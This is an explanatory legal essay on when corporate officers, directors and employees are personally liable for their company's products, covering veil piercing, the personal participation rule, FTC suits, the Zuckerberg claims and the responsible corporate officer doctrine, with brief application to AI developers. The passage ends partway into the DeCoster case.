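# Personal Liability of Corporate Officers and Employees for Company Products, and What It Means for AI Developers

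## What does the corporate form protect, and whom?

Corporate officers and employees are personally liable when they must answer, with their own money or liberty, for harm done by their company's products. This is uncommon. When a car, a drug or a piece of software injures someone, the injured person normally sues the company, and the company or its insurer pays. But company law has never given the people inside a company general immunity. A director (a member of the board), an officer (a senior manager such as the chief executive) or any other employee can be sued or prosecuted over a product, depending on what that person did and knew. The same rules apply to companies that build artificial intelligence, where one founder may own a large part of the business, run it and approve the release of its models.

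### The company as a separate person

A company is a legal person, distinct from the people who set it up, own it or work for it. It holds property, signs contracts, borrows and goes to court in its own name. English law settled the extent of this separation in Salomon v Salomon (1897). Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, had turned his business into a company in which he held all but six of some 20,000 shares. When it failed, the House of Lords refused to make him pay the company's creditors.

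Because a company is legally separate from its shareholders, they do not owe its debts. This rule is called limited liability. In *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) give the example of a person who pays $100 for stock and risks only that $100. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, stockholders do not owe the company's debts unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, but they may still be liable "by reason of their own conduct or acts".

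The usual justification for limited liability is economic. Akey and Appel (2019) note in *The Limits of Limited Liability* that many people credit it with economic growth and the development of capital markets. Easterbrook and Fischel explain the mechanism. An investor who could lose a house over a few shares would buy into very few companies and watch each one closely. The investor would also have to watch the other shareholders, because if they couldn't pay their part of the company's debts, richer shareholders would have to pay more. Shares would be worth less to wealthy buyers than to others, so no single market price could form. With limited liability, investors can spread their money, shares trade at one price, and a bidder can buy out a badly run firm without becoming personally liable for its debts. Managers can also back a risky new product with a positive expected return, since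 its failure won't ruin investors with diversified portfolios.

This reasoning is strongest for creditors who chose to deal with the company. A bank can charge more interest or demand security, but a pedestrian hit by the company's truck had no chance to negotiate. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, accepts that the rule pushes some costs of doing business onto people who had no choice. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman go much further, arguing that a company that could never pay for the worst accident it might cause has reason to spend too little on preventing it. They also argue that investors have reason to put too much money into hazardous industries. They suggest making shareholders pay for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) in proportion to their holdings.

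Hansmann and Kraakman offer suggestive evidence that firms organise themselves to escape claims. It includes a study that found small firms multiplying in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, but they acknowledge that the study does not separate independent firms from subsidiaries of large ones. Easterbrook and Fischel concede that injured outsiders bear a risk nobody pays them for, but expect it to stay small because companies have their own incentives to insure. Limited liability for torts remains the general rule.

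### Owners, managers and wrongdoers

Limited liability protects people as owners. Managers and other employees do not need it, because they never owed the company's debts. They are also not automatically liable for what their colleagues do. Vicarious liability, an employer's liability for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, falls on the company. If a technician wires a batch of heaters carelessly and a house burns down, the manufacturer must pay even if its hiring, training and supervision were faultless. The chief executive is not automatically liable, because the technician's employer is the company and the chief executive is a fellow employee. *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* (Glynn, 2004) proposed making top officers liable for their firms' torts, and remarked that few others had seriously considered the idea.

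A company can avoid liability for an employee's act if the employee strayed far enough from the job. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that much depends on how the act relates to the employee's job description. Under the personal participation rule, however, a person who commits, directs or authorises a civil wrong is personally liable for it, even when acting for a company.

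The legal separation between a company and an individual can therefore count against the individual. In Cedric Kushner Promotions v. King (2001), which FindLaw reproduces, a boxing promoter sued Don King under a federal racketeering statute that applies to a "person" who conducts the affairs of an "enterprise" through a pattern of crimes. The enterprise was a company of which King was president and sole shareholder. A lower court had dismissed the case on the ground that an employee acting within his authority was part of his company. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that King and the company were legally distinct and that this was enough for the suit to proceed. The justices assumed the promoter's allegations were true for the purpose of the ruling and did not decide whether they were.

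The distinction between owning a company and taking part in its operations is clearest in the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998). The federal government wanted CPC International to pay for cleaning up waste from a chemical plant that its subsidiary had run. The justices held that CPC could be liable for the subsidiary's acts only if a court pierced the corporate veil, setting limited liability aside, but could be liable for its own acts if it had managed or directed the plant's operations relating to the waste. Owning the subsidiary and choosing its board did not count as managing or directing those operations. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts partly because a man who worked for CPC and held no post at the subsidiary had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. Similarly, the liability of a founder who owns shares in an AI developer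 would depend on whether a court pierced the veil or, separately, on what the founder personally did.

### When courts pierce the veil

In veil piercing, a court sets aside limited liability and makes an owner pay the company's debts. The tests vary by state, but judges commonly consider whether the owner controlled the company so completely that it was a mere "alter ego", whether the owner gave it far too little money for the risks of its business (undercapitalisation), and whether respecting its separateness would protect a fraud or cause an injustice. Control alone is not enough, since every sole owner has it.

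Beyond that, the doctrine is notoriously untidy. Macey and Mitts, in *Finding Order in the Morass* (2014), list further factors, such as mixing personal and company assets or skipping corporate formalities, and note that some courts have counted paying dividends as a reason to pierce while others have counted failing to pay them. They found no case in which a court pierced solely because a company had too little capital, and their computer analysis of 9,380 opinions found that undercapitalisation predicted the result poorly. They argue that judges actually pierce for one of three reasons: to carry out a statute, to remedy a misrepresentation to creditors, or to stop owners from stripping a failing company of its assets. Gevurtz, in *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil?*, examined more than 300 decisions that did pierce and concluded that deception of creditors or improper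 removal of assets could justify about three-quarters of them. Someone hurt by a product will find the deception ground hard to use, because they usually relied on no promise about who would pay.

Thompson's study covered about 1,600 reported decisions through 1985, and courts pierced the corporate veil in 40.18% of them, according to the law firm page FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*. That rate covers only disputes that reached a reported ruling, so it doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary shareholder. Thompson found piercing only in close corporations (companies with few shareholders) and within corporate groups, never in a public company, and the likelihood rose as the number of shareholders fell. He also found that courts pierced less often in tort cases than in contract cases, while *Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010) found the reverse. Both studies found that courts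 pierced more often against individual shareholders than against corporate ones.

Veil piercing is therefore mainly a risk for owners. A founder who owns 40% of a private company is a far more plausible target than a pension fund with a tiny stake in a listed one, although the size of the stake is not itself a ground for piercing. Separate accounts, a working board and adequate capital or insurance make a strong defence. An engineer who owns no shares has no limited liability for a court to set aside. Arbel and colleagues rely on the same doctrine in their proposal for companies owned by humans and run by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers). The owners would keep limited liability, but courts would pierce the veil if the owners had left the company with too little capital or mixed its assets with their own.

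### Three kinds of case and two standards of proof

An individual can face three kinds of proceeding over a product. Someone the product injured may sue for damages. A prosecutor may bring criminal charges, which can end in a fine or prison. Shareholders may bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers, for losses their misconduct caused the company. Any damages from that suit go to the company, not directly to the people the product injured.

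The Delaware Code lets a company adopt a clause that excuses its directors and officers in advance from paying damages for some breaches of duty. The clause can never excuse bad faith or a knowing violation of law, and it can never excuse officers in a suit on the company's behalf. It covers only claims by the company and its stockholders, so it is no defence against a claim by an injured customer.

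In an ordinary civil suit, the claimant must show that the alleged facts are more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same emails and test reports can therefore be enough for a large award of damages but not for a conviction.

### The ladder of mental elements

Most crimes also require a mental element, meaning a particular state of mind at the time of the act. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, defines four mental elements and also allows for offences that require none. The differences are easiest to see with a single product, here a household heater that can catch fire.

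| Mental element | What the prosecutor must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The harm was the person's conscious object | A technician disables a heater's cut-off switch in order to burn down a customer's warehouse |
| Knowledge | The person was aware that the harm was practically certain | A manager ships a batch after every unit tested has caught fire in normal use |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk | A manager reads a warning that one heater in 500 may ignite, and ships to meet a deadline |
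| Criminal negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care | A manager releases a new heater without ever asking whether anyone has tested it |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the person's state of mind | A shop sells a heater without a working cut-off switch, which a statute forbids, because of a hidden fault at the supplier |

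Product cases often depend on whether a manager was reckless, meaning they knew of a risk and disregarded it, or only negligent, meaning they failed to notice a risk they should have seen. Internal reports and messages are the natural evidence because they can show what the manager knew. Proof of a higher state of mind also satisfies any lower one, so a prosecutor who proves knowledge has also proved recklessness. Where a statute names no mental element, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness. It allows strict liability only for minor violations and under statutes outside the Code where the legislature plainly intended it.

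Civil liability generally requires less fault than criminal liability. Ordinary negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and the failure need not be gross. Many states also hold the seller of a defective product strictly liable for damages, but the seller is normally the company, and its employees do not become strictly liable merely by working there.

### A worked example

Suppose a product does $500 million of harm and its maker has $100 million, with no insurance and no other creditors. Victims who win their cases collect 20 cents on the dollar, leaving $400 million unpaid. A passive investor bought 0.05% of the shares for $50,000. The founder and chief executive holds 30% of the shares and has $40 million in other assets. An engineer who worked on the product has $300,000 in savings and no shares.

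| Person | Loss as an owner | Share of the unpaid $400 million | Exposure for own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive investor | $50,000 | None | None, having decided nothing |
| Founder and chief executive | A stake worth $30 million on the company's assets | None, unless a court pierces the veil; then up to all of it | Damages if the founder took part in the wrong; prison if the conduct was a crime |
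| Engineer | None | None | Damages if the engineer's own carelessness caused the harm; prison if the conduct was a crime |

The investor's loss stops at $50,000 because the shares are fully paid. Under Delaware's section on unpaid shares, in Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025), a shareholder can owe only the balance still due on them. Under the rule that Hansmann and Kraakman favour, this investor would owe another $200,000, and the founder $120 million.

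The founder's personal liability depends on facts that the company's balance sheet does not show. If the founder drained company accounts once the claims began, a court may pierce the corporate veil. If the accounts are clean but the founder approved the release knowing of the defect, limited liability does not apply, because the claim concerns the founder's own act. The judgment could cover the entire harm, depending on the state's rules for dividing damages among defendants. But the founder's $40 million would raise the victims' recovery to only 28 cents on the dollar, and personal bankruptcy would generally prevent them from collecting more. Shareholders might also bring a derivative suit over the $100 million that the company lost.

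The engineer faces less risk than the size of the harm suggests. The company is liable for the engineer's carelessness, and a claimant who also won against the engineer could recover at most another 0.06% of the total. However, a company with nothing left cannot keep a promise to cover its staff's legal costs, and a prosecutor can charge the engineer whether or not the engineer has money.

Secured debt leaves the victims with even less because, as Hansmann and Kraakman explain, secured lenders collect before people with tort claims. If a bank held security over $60 million of the company's assets, the victims would share the remaining $40 million, or 8 cents on the dollar.

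Economists call a company judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully and therefore has too little reason to take care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to the developers of the most advanced AI systems. It uses damages of about $20 billion as a practical test because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that amount. An engineer's savings are negligible against a shortfall on that scale. A founder's fortune might cover more of it, but if that fortune consists largely of shares in the developer, a judgment that bankrupts the company also wipes out most of the founder's wealth.

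## When can an injured person sue an officer directly?

The personal participation rule comes from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An agent here is a person such as a director or an employee, not an AI agent. The American Law Institute states the rule in section 7.01 of its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow. An agent whose tort harms someone is liable to that person, even if the agent was acting for an employer and the employer is also liable. Business Law Today gives the example of a person who drives carelessly while working for a limited liability company and causes an accident. The victim can sue the driver even if the company is also liable.

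Leung's *Directors' Liability to Third Parties* gives two reasons for suing directors as well as the company. The company may be insolvent, and a personal claim puts pressure on the directors, which can make it easier to settle.

The rule is simple to apply to a driver but harder to apply to an executive, who rarely handles the product that injures someone. The plaintiff has to show that the executive owed the victim a duty and breached it through their own act, order or decision.

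### A duty to the victim

The Supreme Court of California addressed both points in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Assn* (1986). Frances T. owned a unit in a condominium complex during a wave of burglaries and robberies there. After a burglar broke into her home in April 1980, she and her neighbours repeatedly asked the owners' association for better lighting. The board did nothing for months, so she put up her own lights. The directors ordered her to remove them because the association's rules forbade alterations to common areas without permission. Her new lights shared a circuit with the old ones, so to obey she had to switch off every light outside her unit. That night an intruder raped and robbed her.

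She sued the association and its directors individually. The trial judge dismissed the whole suit, but the justices revived the negligence claims against both. Because there had been no trial, they assumed her account was true and did not decide whether the directors had been careless.

The directors had argued that they only had to meet the business judgment rule, the standard that corporate law sets for board decisions. The justices answered that this rule covers what directors owe to the corporation and its members, and does not replace everyone's duty to avoid exposing other people to an unreasonable risk of injury. By enforcing the ban on alterations, the directors had met their duty to Frances T. as a member of the association, so her claim for breach of that duty failed. But the order could still have been negligent towards her as a resident, because it left her home in darkness.

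To win against a director personally, a plaintiff in California must prove two things:

1. The director authorised, directed or took part in the harmful conduct. Alternatively, the director knew or reasonably should have known of a hazard under the directors' control that could injure the plaintiff, and negligently failed to deal with it.
2. An ordinarily prudent person who knew what the director knew would not have acted in the same way.

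Directors also have a defence if their conduct was not "clearly unreasonable under the circumstances known to them at that time". This protects a director who sensibly follows an expert's advice or who leaves a decision to a subordinate in a better position to make it.

The phrase "should have known" suggests broader liability than the rest of the opinion supports. The justices also wrote that a general duty to manage the property would not have been enough without specific knowledge of the danger. The precedent they treated as directly on point, Dwyer v. Lanan & Snow Lumber (1956), involved an explicit warning. A sawmill manager told the company's president that a line was poorly secured and might fall, as it had before. The president did nothing, the line fell, and the president was liable to the person it injured. A plaintiff with evidence of such a warning is in a much stronger position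 than one who argues that the executive should have asked more questions.

Chief Justice Bird agreed with the result but was more cautious about holding directors liable for failing to act. Because the law seldom requires one person to protect another, she would have looked for a special relationship between director and victim. Such a relationship arises when an agent takes over the employer's task of protecting people and they rely on that protection. Two other justices dissented in part. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Condo Boards May Be Liable in Crimes, Justices Rule*, Justice Mosk warned that the decision exposed volunteer directors to "unwarranted and potentially substantial civil liability".

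The kind of harm matters too. In an earlier case, United States Liability Insurance v. Haidinger-Hayes (1970), the same court refused to make a company's president pay for a client's financial losses, because they resulted from business he conducted in good faith. Courts have mostly limited the personal liability of agents for negligence to physical injury. A person burned by an overheating battery therefore has a better claim against a careless executive than a business does when it loses money because its accounting software fails. This limit does not protect an executive who lies to a customer, since fraud is an intentional wrong.

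### Why a title is not enough

The Supreme Court of California also explained why a senior post does not by itself make anyone liable for the company's torts. A plaintiff could describe almost anything a company does as approved by its directors, at least implicitly. If authority over the business were enough, every director would in effect guarantee the conduct of every employee, and the company's separate legal personality would not protect its managers. To be liable, directors must "participate in the wrong or authorize or direct that it be done".

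Courts therefore examine each person separately. A director who votes for a wrongful act is personally liable for it, while one who opposed it or took no part can present evidence of that. Frances T. alleged that every director participated, which was enough for her case to proceed, but at trial she would have had to prove that each of them was negligent.

### When the wrong belongs to the company

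When the wrongful act is legally the company's own and the claimant accuses a director only of bringing it about, English law treats the director as an accessory. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024). Kashif Ahmed and his sister Bushra were directors of Hornby Street, a company that sold clothing with a "Santa Monica Polo Club" logo for roughly ten years. The owners of the "Beverly Hills Polo Club" trade marks sued the company and both directors.

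A company can infringe a trade mark without knowing it, since liability is strict. The trial judge found that Hornby Street, which no longer exists, had infringed, and held the Ahmeds jointly liable without finding that they knew or should have known that customers might confuse the two brands. The judge also ordered them to hand over their own profits from the infringement, including 10% of their salaries for the period.

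The justices unanimously ruled for the Ahmeds, although they rejected the siblings' broadest argument. The Ahmeds had claimed that directors who act in good faith and with reasonable care cannot be jointly liable, because the law treats their acts as the company's. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, found no such exemption in English law. But he held that an accessory is liable only if they know the essential facts that make the other person's act wrongful. This rule applies to all accessories, not only directors, even where the main wrongdoer is strictly liable. English law already required knowledge for inducing a breach of contract, and Lord Leggatt saw no logical reason why strict liability for the company should mean strict liability for those who helped it. *The Mental Element of Accessory Liability in Tort* (2025), a comment in the Cambridge Law Journal, calls the judgment compelling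 and predicts that the principle will matter well beyond trade marks.

This rule conflicts with *Frances T.* less than it appears to, because the two courts were dealing with different wrongs. Frances T. accused the directors of their own negligence, and in California it was enough that they should have known of the danger. The Ahmeds had committed no infringement themselves, since the company had made every sale, so they could be liable only as accessories, which in England requires actual knowledge. An English claimant who can prove that a director was personally negligent does not need accessory liability, but one who can show only that the director ran a company that broke a strict-liability rule must prove knowledge.

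### Why strict product liability stays with the business

Strict liability for defective products normally applies only to the companies that sell them, partly because of the rule's purpose. In Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963), which launched the modern doctrine, California's highest court said that purpose was to make manufacturers, rather than injured people who cannot protect themselves, bear the cost of injuries from defective products. A manufacturer can build that cost into its prices and insure against it, but a salaried manager has no revenue from the product to pay it from.

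Another, more technical reason is that the employee who designed the product or approved its release did not sell it. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly that Hornby Street, not the Ahmeds, made the sales, and that ordinary pay at the market rate was not a profit from them. A victim who sues an employee over a defective product will therefore usually have to prove negligence or something worse. Someone who sells products in their own name, without a company, does not have this protection.

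With AI, even the company may not be strictly liable. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) noted that the few courts to have considered the question had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object, though some states might well decide otherwise for AI. It also noted that product liability combines strict rules with others that resemble negligence, and that the mix varies by state.

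### Consumer protection suits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can sue individuals under a different test. ZwillGen's *FTC Take Note* (2024) quotes it from FTC v. Cyberspace.com, a 2006 federal appeals court decision. The FTC must show that the individual took part directly in the deceptive practice or had authority to control it. It must also show that the individual actually knew of the misrepresentation, was recklessly indifferent to whether it was true, or was aware that fraud was highly probable and deliberately avoided the truth.

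Most chief executives have authority to control, so the main limit on the test is its requirement about the person's state of mind. ZwillGen, a defence-side law firm, calls the test very similar to the ordinary tort rule. That understates the difference, because control alone does not count as participation in an ordinary tort suit.

The FTC won on this basis against Kristy Ross, a vice-president of Innovative Marketing. The company ran online advertisements that faked scans of people's computers, reported nonexistent viruses and other problems, and sold software to fix them. After a trial, a federal judge found that Ross had taken part in the scheme, had authority to control it, and knew of the deception or was at least recklessly indifferent to it. The judge held her liable, together with other defendants, for more than $163 million. A federal appeals court upheld the judgment in 2014.

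The FTC would now find it harder to win that much money. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had relied on for such awards lets judges order a defendant to stop the conduct but not to pay money. The FTC can still obtain money by other routes, with more conditions. The Court did not consider the test for individual liability. According to ZwillGen, the agency used to reserve claims against individuals for businesses that were hard to tell apart from the person running them, but has more recently brought them against executives of much larger companies.

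### The claims against Mark Zuckerberg

In hundreds of lawsuits in a federal court in California, plaintiffs accuse Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap of designing social media platforms that foster compulsive use by children. In 25 of them, the plaintiffs also sued Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. They accused him of fraudulently and negligently concealing or misrepresenting the platforms' dangers, rather than of negligent design, and that choice largely decided the outcome.

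Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the claims twice in 2024, applying the law of 13 states. Her first decision, in April, was the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2024). At the hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers had confirmed that their claims rested only on what Zuckerberg had not said. Silence is wrongful only if the person has a duty to speak, and the lawyers argued that Zuckerberg had this duty on three grounds: he knew far more than users did about how the platforms harmed minors, he had given the public incomplete information about safety, and he was the famous and trusted face of the company.

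The judge rejected all three. In the cases the plaintiffs cited, a duty to disclose arose between people who were doing business with each other or had some other special relationship. These plaintiffs had never dealt with Zuckerberg personally, but had used his company's platforms and perhaps heard him speak in public. She reasoned that a duty to disclose based on fame would apply to anyone the public recognised.

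She did let the plaintiffs try again on the theory that Zuckerberg had participated in Meta's own concealment. They seemed to have a chance, because at a hearing in July the judge observed that many chief executives are hands-off and said it was not clear to her that Zuckerberg was one of them (Atkins, 2024, *Judge Questions Zuckerberg's Bid To Dodge Liability In MDL*).

In November she dismissed these claims too. Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram* reports the plaintiffs' allegations that Zuckerberg had a controlling stake in the company and kept tight control over design decisions. They also alleged that he knew of research linking the platforms to body image problems in young girls, turned down resources for child safety, and made reassuring public statements about safety. In 2020, they alleged, he stopped a ban on camera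 filters that imitate plastic surgery, although almost two dozen experts favoured it.

The judge concluded that none of this amounted to taking part in concealment. The plaintiffs had not identified any occasion when Zuckerberg told anyone to suppress information, and rejecting a safety proposal was a decision about the product, not a decision to hide something. According to ZwillGen, the judge held that treating control as participation would "dissolve the distinction between a chief executive and the corporation" and could make him liable for failing to publish any negative internal report he received.

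The ruling is therefore narrower than its headlines suggested. Zuckerberg's alleged decision on the filters looks much more like participation in a harmful design than in a cover-up, but the judge had no personal claim for negligent design before her and did not say whether one would have succeeded. She also acknowledged that evidence from discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, might reveal a more active role. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Insurance Journal (2024) that they would keep gathering evidence. In New Mexico's own child safety suit, a state judge similarly dropped Zuckerberg as a defendant but, according to Fortune (2024), noted that this could change with the evidence.

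Since then, plaintiffs have won against Meta but not against Zuckerberg. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health and awarded $6 million. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that jurors did not find Zuckerberg's testimony credible. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Zuckerberg must also testify at a second Los Angeles trial, which also concerns claims against Meta.

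A separate suit against Zuckerberg personally has got further. The attorney general of Washington, DC, is suing him under the District's consumer protection law over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that misused Facebook users' data. In May 2026 Judge Darlene Soltys refused to dismiss the case. MLex's *DC judge denies Zuckerberg's bid to dismiss DC Cambridge Analytica suit* (2026) quotes her finding that the District had alleged enough to show that "Mr. Zuckerberg himself contributed to and caused misrepresentations" about users' privacy and control of their data. Mealey's' *Zuckerberg's Dismissal Motion Denied In Facebook Data-Sharing Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she also rejected his arguments that the District could not bring a second action against him after its earlier litigation and that the court had no jurisdiction over him. The District still has to prove its allegations,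 and the decision does not affect the federal ruling, which concerned different claims under different laws.

### What a plaintiff must plead

A federal judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, but gives no weight to bare conclusions such as "the chief executive authorised the wrongdoing". The same problem faces anyone who sues the chief executive of an AI developer. For a negligence claim over a household heater that caught fire, the complaint would need to set out:

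- **The injury.** Burns or a death make a far stronger personal claim than lost money.
- **The officer's duty to the victim.** It is not enough that the officer managed the company badly. The plaintiff must show that the officer created the danger, or had power over a known hazard and left it alone.
- **The officer's own act or failure to act.** This could be a vote, an order to ship or a refusal to approve a recall, preferably with a date and a document.
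- **What the officer knew at the time.** A test report addressed to the officer is much better evidence than the officer's general responsibility for safety.
- **Why the decision was clearly unreasonable.** If engineers had advised that the heater was safe, the complaint must explain why the officer should not have believed them.
- **How the decision caused the injury.** If the fire would have happened anyway, the claim fails.

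A plaintiff who alleges fraud must also state who made the false statement, what they said, and when, where and how they said it. If the fraud was silence, the complaint must state what information was missing, where it should have appeared, and why the officer personally had a duty to disclose it. To hold the officer liable for the company's concealment, the complaint must also describe the officer's part in hiding the information. Alleging that the officer gave an instruction to delete the test report could be enough, but alleging only an order to ship the heater would not.

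## When can an officer be convicted of a violation they did not know about?

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a jury can convict an officer of violating some American public health laws even if the officer knew nothing about the violation, as long as the officer had the power to prevent it and failed to. Most other crimes require a mental element, such as knowledge or intent. Injured people who sue an officer usually have to prove what the officer did, and often what the officer knew.

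The doctrine grew out of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Act makes it a crime to ship adulterated (contaminated or impure) or misbranded (wrongly labelled) food or drugs across state lines, or to cause such a shipment. A violation is normally a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison. It is a felony, punishable by up to three years, if the person intended to defraud or mislead, or has a previous conviction under the Act. The misdemeanour applies to "any person" and the Act does not mention company officers, so the courts had to decide whether an executive could be guilty of a company's violation.

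### Dotterweich and the "responsible relation"

Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. Prosecutors charged the company and Dotterweich, its president and general manager, with two counts of shipping misbranded drugs and one of shipping an adulterated drug. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. According to UNODC's *Case Law Database*, the court fined him $500 on each count, suspended payment on two of them, and sentenced him to 60 days' probation.

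An appeals court threw out the conviction. The Act protects a dealer who holds a supplier's signed guaranty that the goods comply, and the judges doubted that Congress expected anyone but the business to obtain one. They concluded that Congress meant to punish only the business, unless the company was a front for its president.

In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through individuals, and that the law had long treated everyone responsible for a misdemeanour as equally guilty. If officers were immune, an illicit business could treat its fines as a "license fee", in the words of a congressional committee.

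Frankfurter admitted that convicting people of violations they had not known about could be hard on them. But he reasoned that someone had to bear the risk of a bad drug, and Congress had placed it on those with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on a public that could not protect itself. He declined to say which employees stood in a "responsible relation" to a violation. That would depend on the evidence in each case, and he trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide sensibly.

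Justice Murphy, writing for the four dissenters, answered that guilt is personal, and that there was no evidence Dotterweich had known of the shipments or taken part in them. He also pointed out that the Senate's version of the previous food and drug law, in 1906, had expressly made officers punishable, but Congress had left this clause out of the final text. In his view, a legislature that wants to make criminals of people with no guilty knowledge has to say so clearly.

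### The Park test

The majority had left open what an officer must have done, or failed to do, to be convicted. The Supreme Court gave a fuller answer in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found rat and mouse droppings, gaps under the doors and a hole gnawed in a bale of Jello.

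The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating. When the inspectors came back in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found rodent-contaminated food.

Acme pleaded guilty to five counts, and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination he accepted that he was responsible for sanitation throughout the company and that, apart from the division head, the same people had been in charge of it in both cities. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250, or $50 a count.

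An appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury to look for any "wrongful action" by Park. The justices reversed that decision by six votes to three. Under Chief Justice Burger's opinion, the prosecution must prove that:

1. The company violated the Act.
2. The officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly.
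3. The officer failed to do so.

The prosecution does not have to prove that the officer knew of the violation or took part in it. It must prove that the officer had authority over the conditions that caused the violation, and being chief executive is not enough by itself. Burger wrote that officers have a duty to find and fix violations, but that their primary duty is to put measures in place that prevent them. An officer can delegate this work but remains responsible for whether the arrangement is adequate. The Philadelphia letter counted against Park because he had learned from it that his system was failing before anyone inspected Baltimore. The test would have allowed the jury to convict him even if he had not known.

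An officer can argue that he or she was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, because the Act does not demand what is "objectively impossible". The officer must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer did have the power. Burger's example suggests that the defence is narrow. Even if no chief executive could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, Park might still have been able to keep rats out of 16 warehouses. An officer whose board had refused to pay for repairs might have a better argument.

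Justice Stewart, dissenting with Justices Marshall and Powell, agreed with much of this. He understood the majority to require negligence and accepted that standard, but objected that the trial judge had not explained it to the jury. The judge had told jurors to convict if Park had "authority and responsibility" in the situation, without saying what responsibility meant. Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they concluded he was guilty.

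### The Purdue Frederick executives

According to *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* (Fleder, 2012), lawyers traditionally expected a guilty plea under *Park* to bring a small fine, no jail and perhaps some probation. The OxyContin case showed that the consequences could be much worse. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to a felony because some of its employees, intending to defraud or mislead, had marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other pain medicines. The company was fined $500,000 and had to pay about $600 million more.

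Three executives, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour. They admitted they had had the authority to prevent the false claims or promptly correct them. They did not admit to fraud, and prosecutors did not accuse them of it. Each received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. The judge also ordered them to give up a total of about $34.5 million of their pay from Purdue.

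A few months later the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) excluded them from federal health programmes for 20 years. Medicare, Medicaid and similar programmes will not pay for anything an excluded person supplies, so excluded people are very hard to employ in the drug industry. The inspector general cut the period to 15 years because the men had helped law enforcement combat abuse of the drug. An administrative judge upheld that term (HHS-OIG, 2009), but an appeals board reduced it to 12 years because it found too little evidence that their offences had harmed patients.

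The men argued in court that an offence requiring no dishonesty could not be a "misdemeanor relating to fraud", the statutory ground for excluding them. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012). It looked at the facts behind the convictions, which included the company's fraud. The court also saw no serious constitutional problem, because exclusion is not a criminal penalty and the government may refuse to deal with officers who could have stopped a fraud against it but did not.

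But the judges found that HHS had not justified the length. Twelve years was four times the statute's normal period, and the earlier cases HHS relied on all involved either a felony or a jail term for Medicare fraud. The judges sent that part of the decision back. One of the three would have upheld the 12 years, while another thought HHS had not properly explained why it could exclude the men at all.

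The Pink Sheet's *Purdue Execs' Exclusion Stands But Court Tells HHS To Justify 12-Year Term* links to a report that the former chief medical officer of Indivior, which makes the opioid addiction drug Suboxone, later challenged his exclusion after the same kind of misdemeanour conviction. Losing a career may matter far more than the fine to a drug executive offered a plea bargain, and the prosecutor may have no power to rule out exclusion.

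### Prison without knowledge

Unlike Dotterweich and Park, Jack and Peter DeCoster went to jail. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), they argued that jailing them was unconstitutional.

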